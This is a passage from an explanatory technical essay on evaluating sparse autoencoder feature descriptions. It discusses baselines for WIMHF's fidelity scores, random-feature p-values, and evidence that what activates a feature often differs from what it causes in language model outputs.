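| Quality of automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a model's output through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The limit of 0.8 still leaves plenty of room for learning. A direction that stays within it can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with another direction perpendicular to its starting point, while two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues froze only the encoder or the decoder, the other half could still adapt. The results therefore show that a good score doesn't require full training, but they don't show that training makes no difference.

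They also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them, including the BatchTopK design that WIMHF uses, recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. Accurate reconstruction therefore isn't enough to show that an autoencoder has found the features that generated its data. WIMHF looks for 32 features rather than thousands, so its recovery rate could be quite different.

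### Why zero is a weak baseline

WIMHF's significance test compares a description's fidelity with zero. A description that passes isn't worthless, but the feature it describes may still be arbitrary, since descriptions of arbitrary features can also score above zero.

In WIMHF's own comparison, the highest-variance embedding dimensions had an average fidelity of 0.20 without any autoencoder. That average is a more realistic baseline than zero, although these dimensions aren't random directions. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 tests, a feature's observed fidelity would have to reach about 0.36 to show that its true fidelity is above 0.20, compared with 0.18 to show that it is above zero.

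Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, build such a baseline into the score. They match features of image models to concepts that people have labelled, then subtract the score that an untrained autoencoder gets from the same matching procedure:

$$\Delta\text{MATCHScore} = \text{MATCHScore} - F_{1,\text{random}}$$

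The subtraction also allows fair comparisons between autoencoders of different sizes. A larger autoencoder has more candidate features for each concept, so its best match tends to be better even when its weights are random.

WIMHF could do the same by describing and scoring 32 features from an autoencoder with random weights. This would take as much work as one ordinary run and would show how much of the average of 0.33 comes from training the autoencoder.

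Giving each feature its own p-value against random features would be more expensive. If $b$ of $N$ random features score at least as high as the feature under test, its p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + N}$$

Even when $b$ is zero, $N$ must be at least 639 for the p-value to fall below WIMHF's corrected threshold of 0.0016. Scoring that many random features, with five candidate descriptions each, would take about 20 times as many labels as WIMHF now collects.

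### What a feature responds to and what it causes

Most descriptions are based on texts that activate a feature. They may not describe how a feature inside a language model affects the model's output, although people often assume they do. To check, researchers have to change the feature's activation and see how the output changes.

Huang and colleagues did this for the GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI had described, using tasks the model could already perform, such as naming a country's capital. Suppose the model is completing "The capital of Canada is", and the researchers replace a neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about France. If the neuron carries the country's identity, the answer should change from Ottawa to Paris.

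On most tasks, neurons with high-scoring descriptions of the relevant concept had no more effect than random neurons. Descriptions about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons whose activations closely followed the relevant words had much larger effects, so activations can be a useful guide to what a neuron does. But Huang and colleagues never found a task in which changing one neuron changed the answer. A description could therefore be right about a neuron's role and still fail this test, because hundreds of other neurons also contribute to the answer.

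Liu and colleagues used DAFI to write two descriptions of each autoencoder feature, one of what activates it and one of the words that become more likely when the researchers strengthen it. Both descriptions passed their tests for 215 of 250 features from Gemma 2 2B. The researchers then compared the two descriptions with help from a language model.

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features | What activates the feature | What the feature promotes |
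|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but related concepts | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

70.7% of the features promote something other than what activates them. The exact share depends on how finely one divides concepts, since tourism and holiday destinations could reasonably count as the same subject. The mismatch is clearer in other cases, such as a feature that activates on the word "alone" and promotes "horrible" and "disgusting". Someone who strengthened that feature to make a model write about solitude would instead make those two words more likely.

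Features with different descriptions can also have similar effects. Zhang and Wang describe two features in a small language model, one that fires on "the" and one that fires on possessives such as "whose". They rarely fire together, and accurate descriptions of their inputs would be very different. Yet their decoder directions are similar, and adding either one to the model's activations usually made the word "aim" more likely. This evidence comes from one hand-picked pair tested on 18 prompts.

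Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that observing a network's activations and outputs is generally not enough to determine what an intervention will do. For example, suppose a network has two internal numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero on every prompt in the data. The data will look the same whether the output is $x_1$ or $x_1 + 5x_2$. But raising $x_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged in the first case and raises it by 5 in the second.

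In general, let $F(x)$ be the output for internal numbers $x$, let $x_0$ be one observed value of $x$, and let $\zeta$ be a direction perpendicular to all differences between observed values. Then

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x - x_0)$$

gives the same output as $F$ on every observed prompt. If an intervention changes the internal numbers by $\bar{u}$ on average, its average effect differs between the two functions by $\bar{u}^\top \zeta$. Unless $\bar{u}$ is itself a combination of the observed differences, a suitable $\zeta$ can make the effect any size, positive or negative. No correlation, regression coefficient or other statistic from the observed prompts can then determine it.

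The proof applies to people who have only observations. Researchers with a network's weights can compute its gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in any direction. Guo and colleagues used gradients to predict the effect of setting single features to zero in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. When there was an effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a regression of the output on the feature's activation.

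The regression used only the last token of each prompt, so it predicted no change for a feature that fired only on earlier tokens. This probably helps explain why it did worse than a coin toss. A description's fidelity score is even weaker evidence of a feature's effects, because its calculation doesn't use the network's output.

A causal test also does not show that training produced a feature. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random autoencoders worked as well as fully trained ones for editing a model's output.

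### Describing a dataset without a causal claim about a network

Most of these causal problems don't affect WIMHF's main use, which is to describe differences between finished responses. Its features come from an embedding model that had no part in writing those responses. Movva and colleagues can say that two responses differ in how much they emphasize sustainability without showing that a feature inside a chatbot caused the difference.

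Heap and colleagues' result is less of a problem here for a similar reason. A feature that reflects patterns in the text rather than something a network learned can't explain the network, but it can still describe the text. Descriptions still need to be just as accurate and specific, because readers rely on them to know what the responses contain.

Even a fidelity of 1 would not show that people reject responses for emphasizing sustainability. Those responses may lose for some other reason, such as preachiness or irrelevance to the request.

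Klotz and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with images, where a feature that seems to track an attribute may respond to something that usually appears with it. They made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the matching features changed in the right direction. WIMHF could use pairs of responses in the same way, such as two otherwise identical answers about formal wear, one of which recommends renting clothes. Running both through the autoencoder would test the description, and asking people to choose between them would test whether the recommendation itself makes people less likely to choose an answer.
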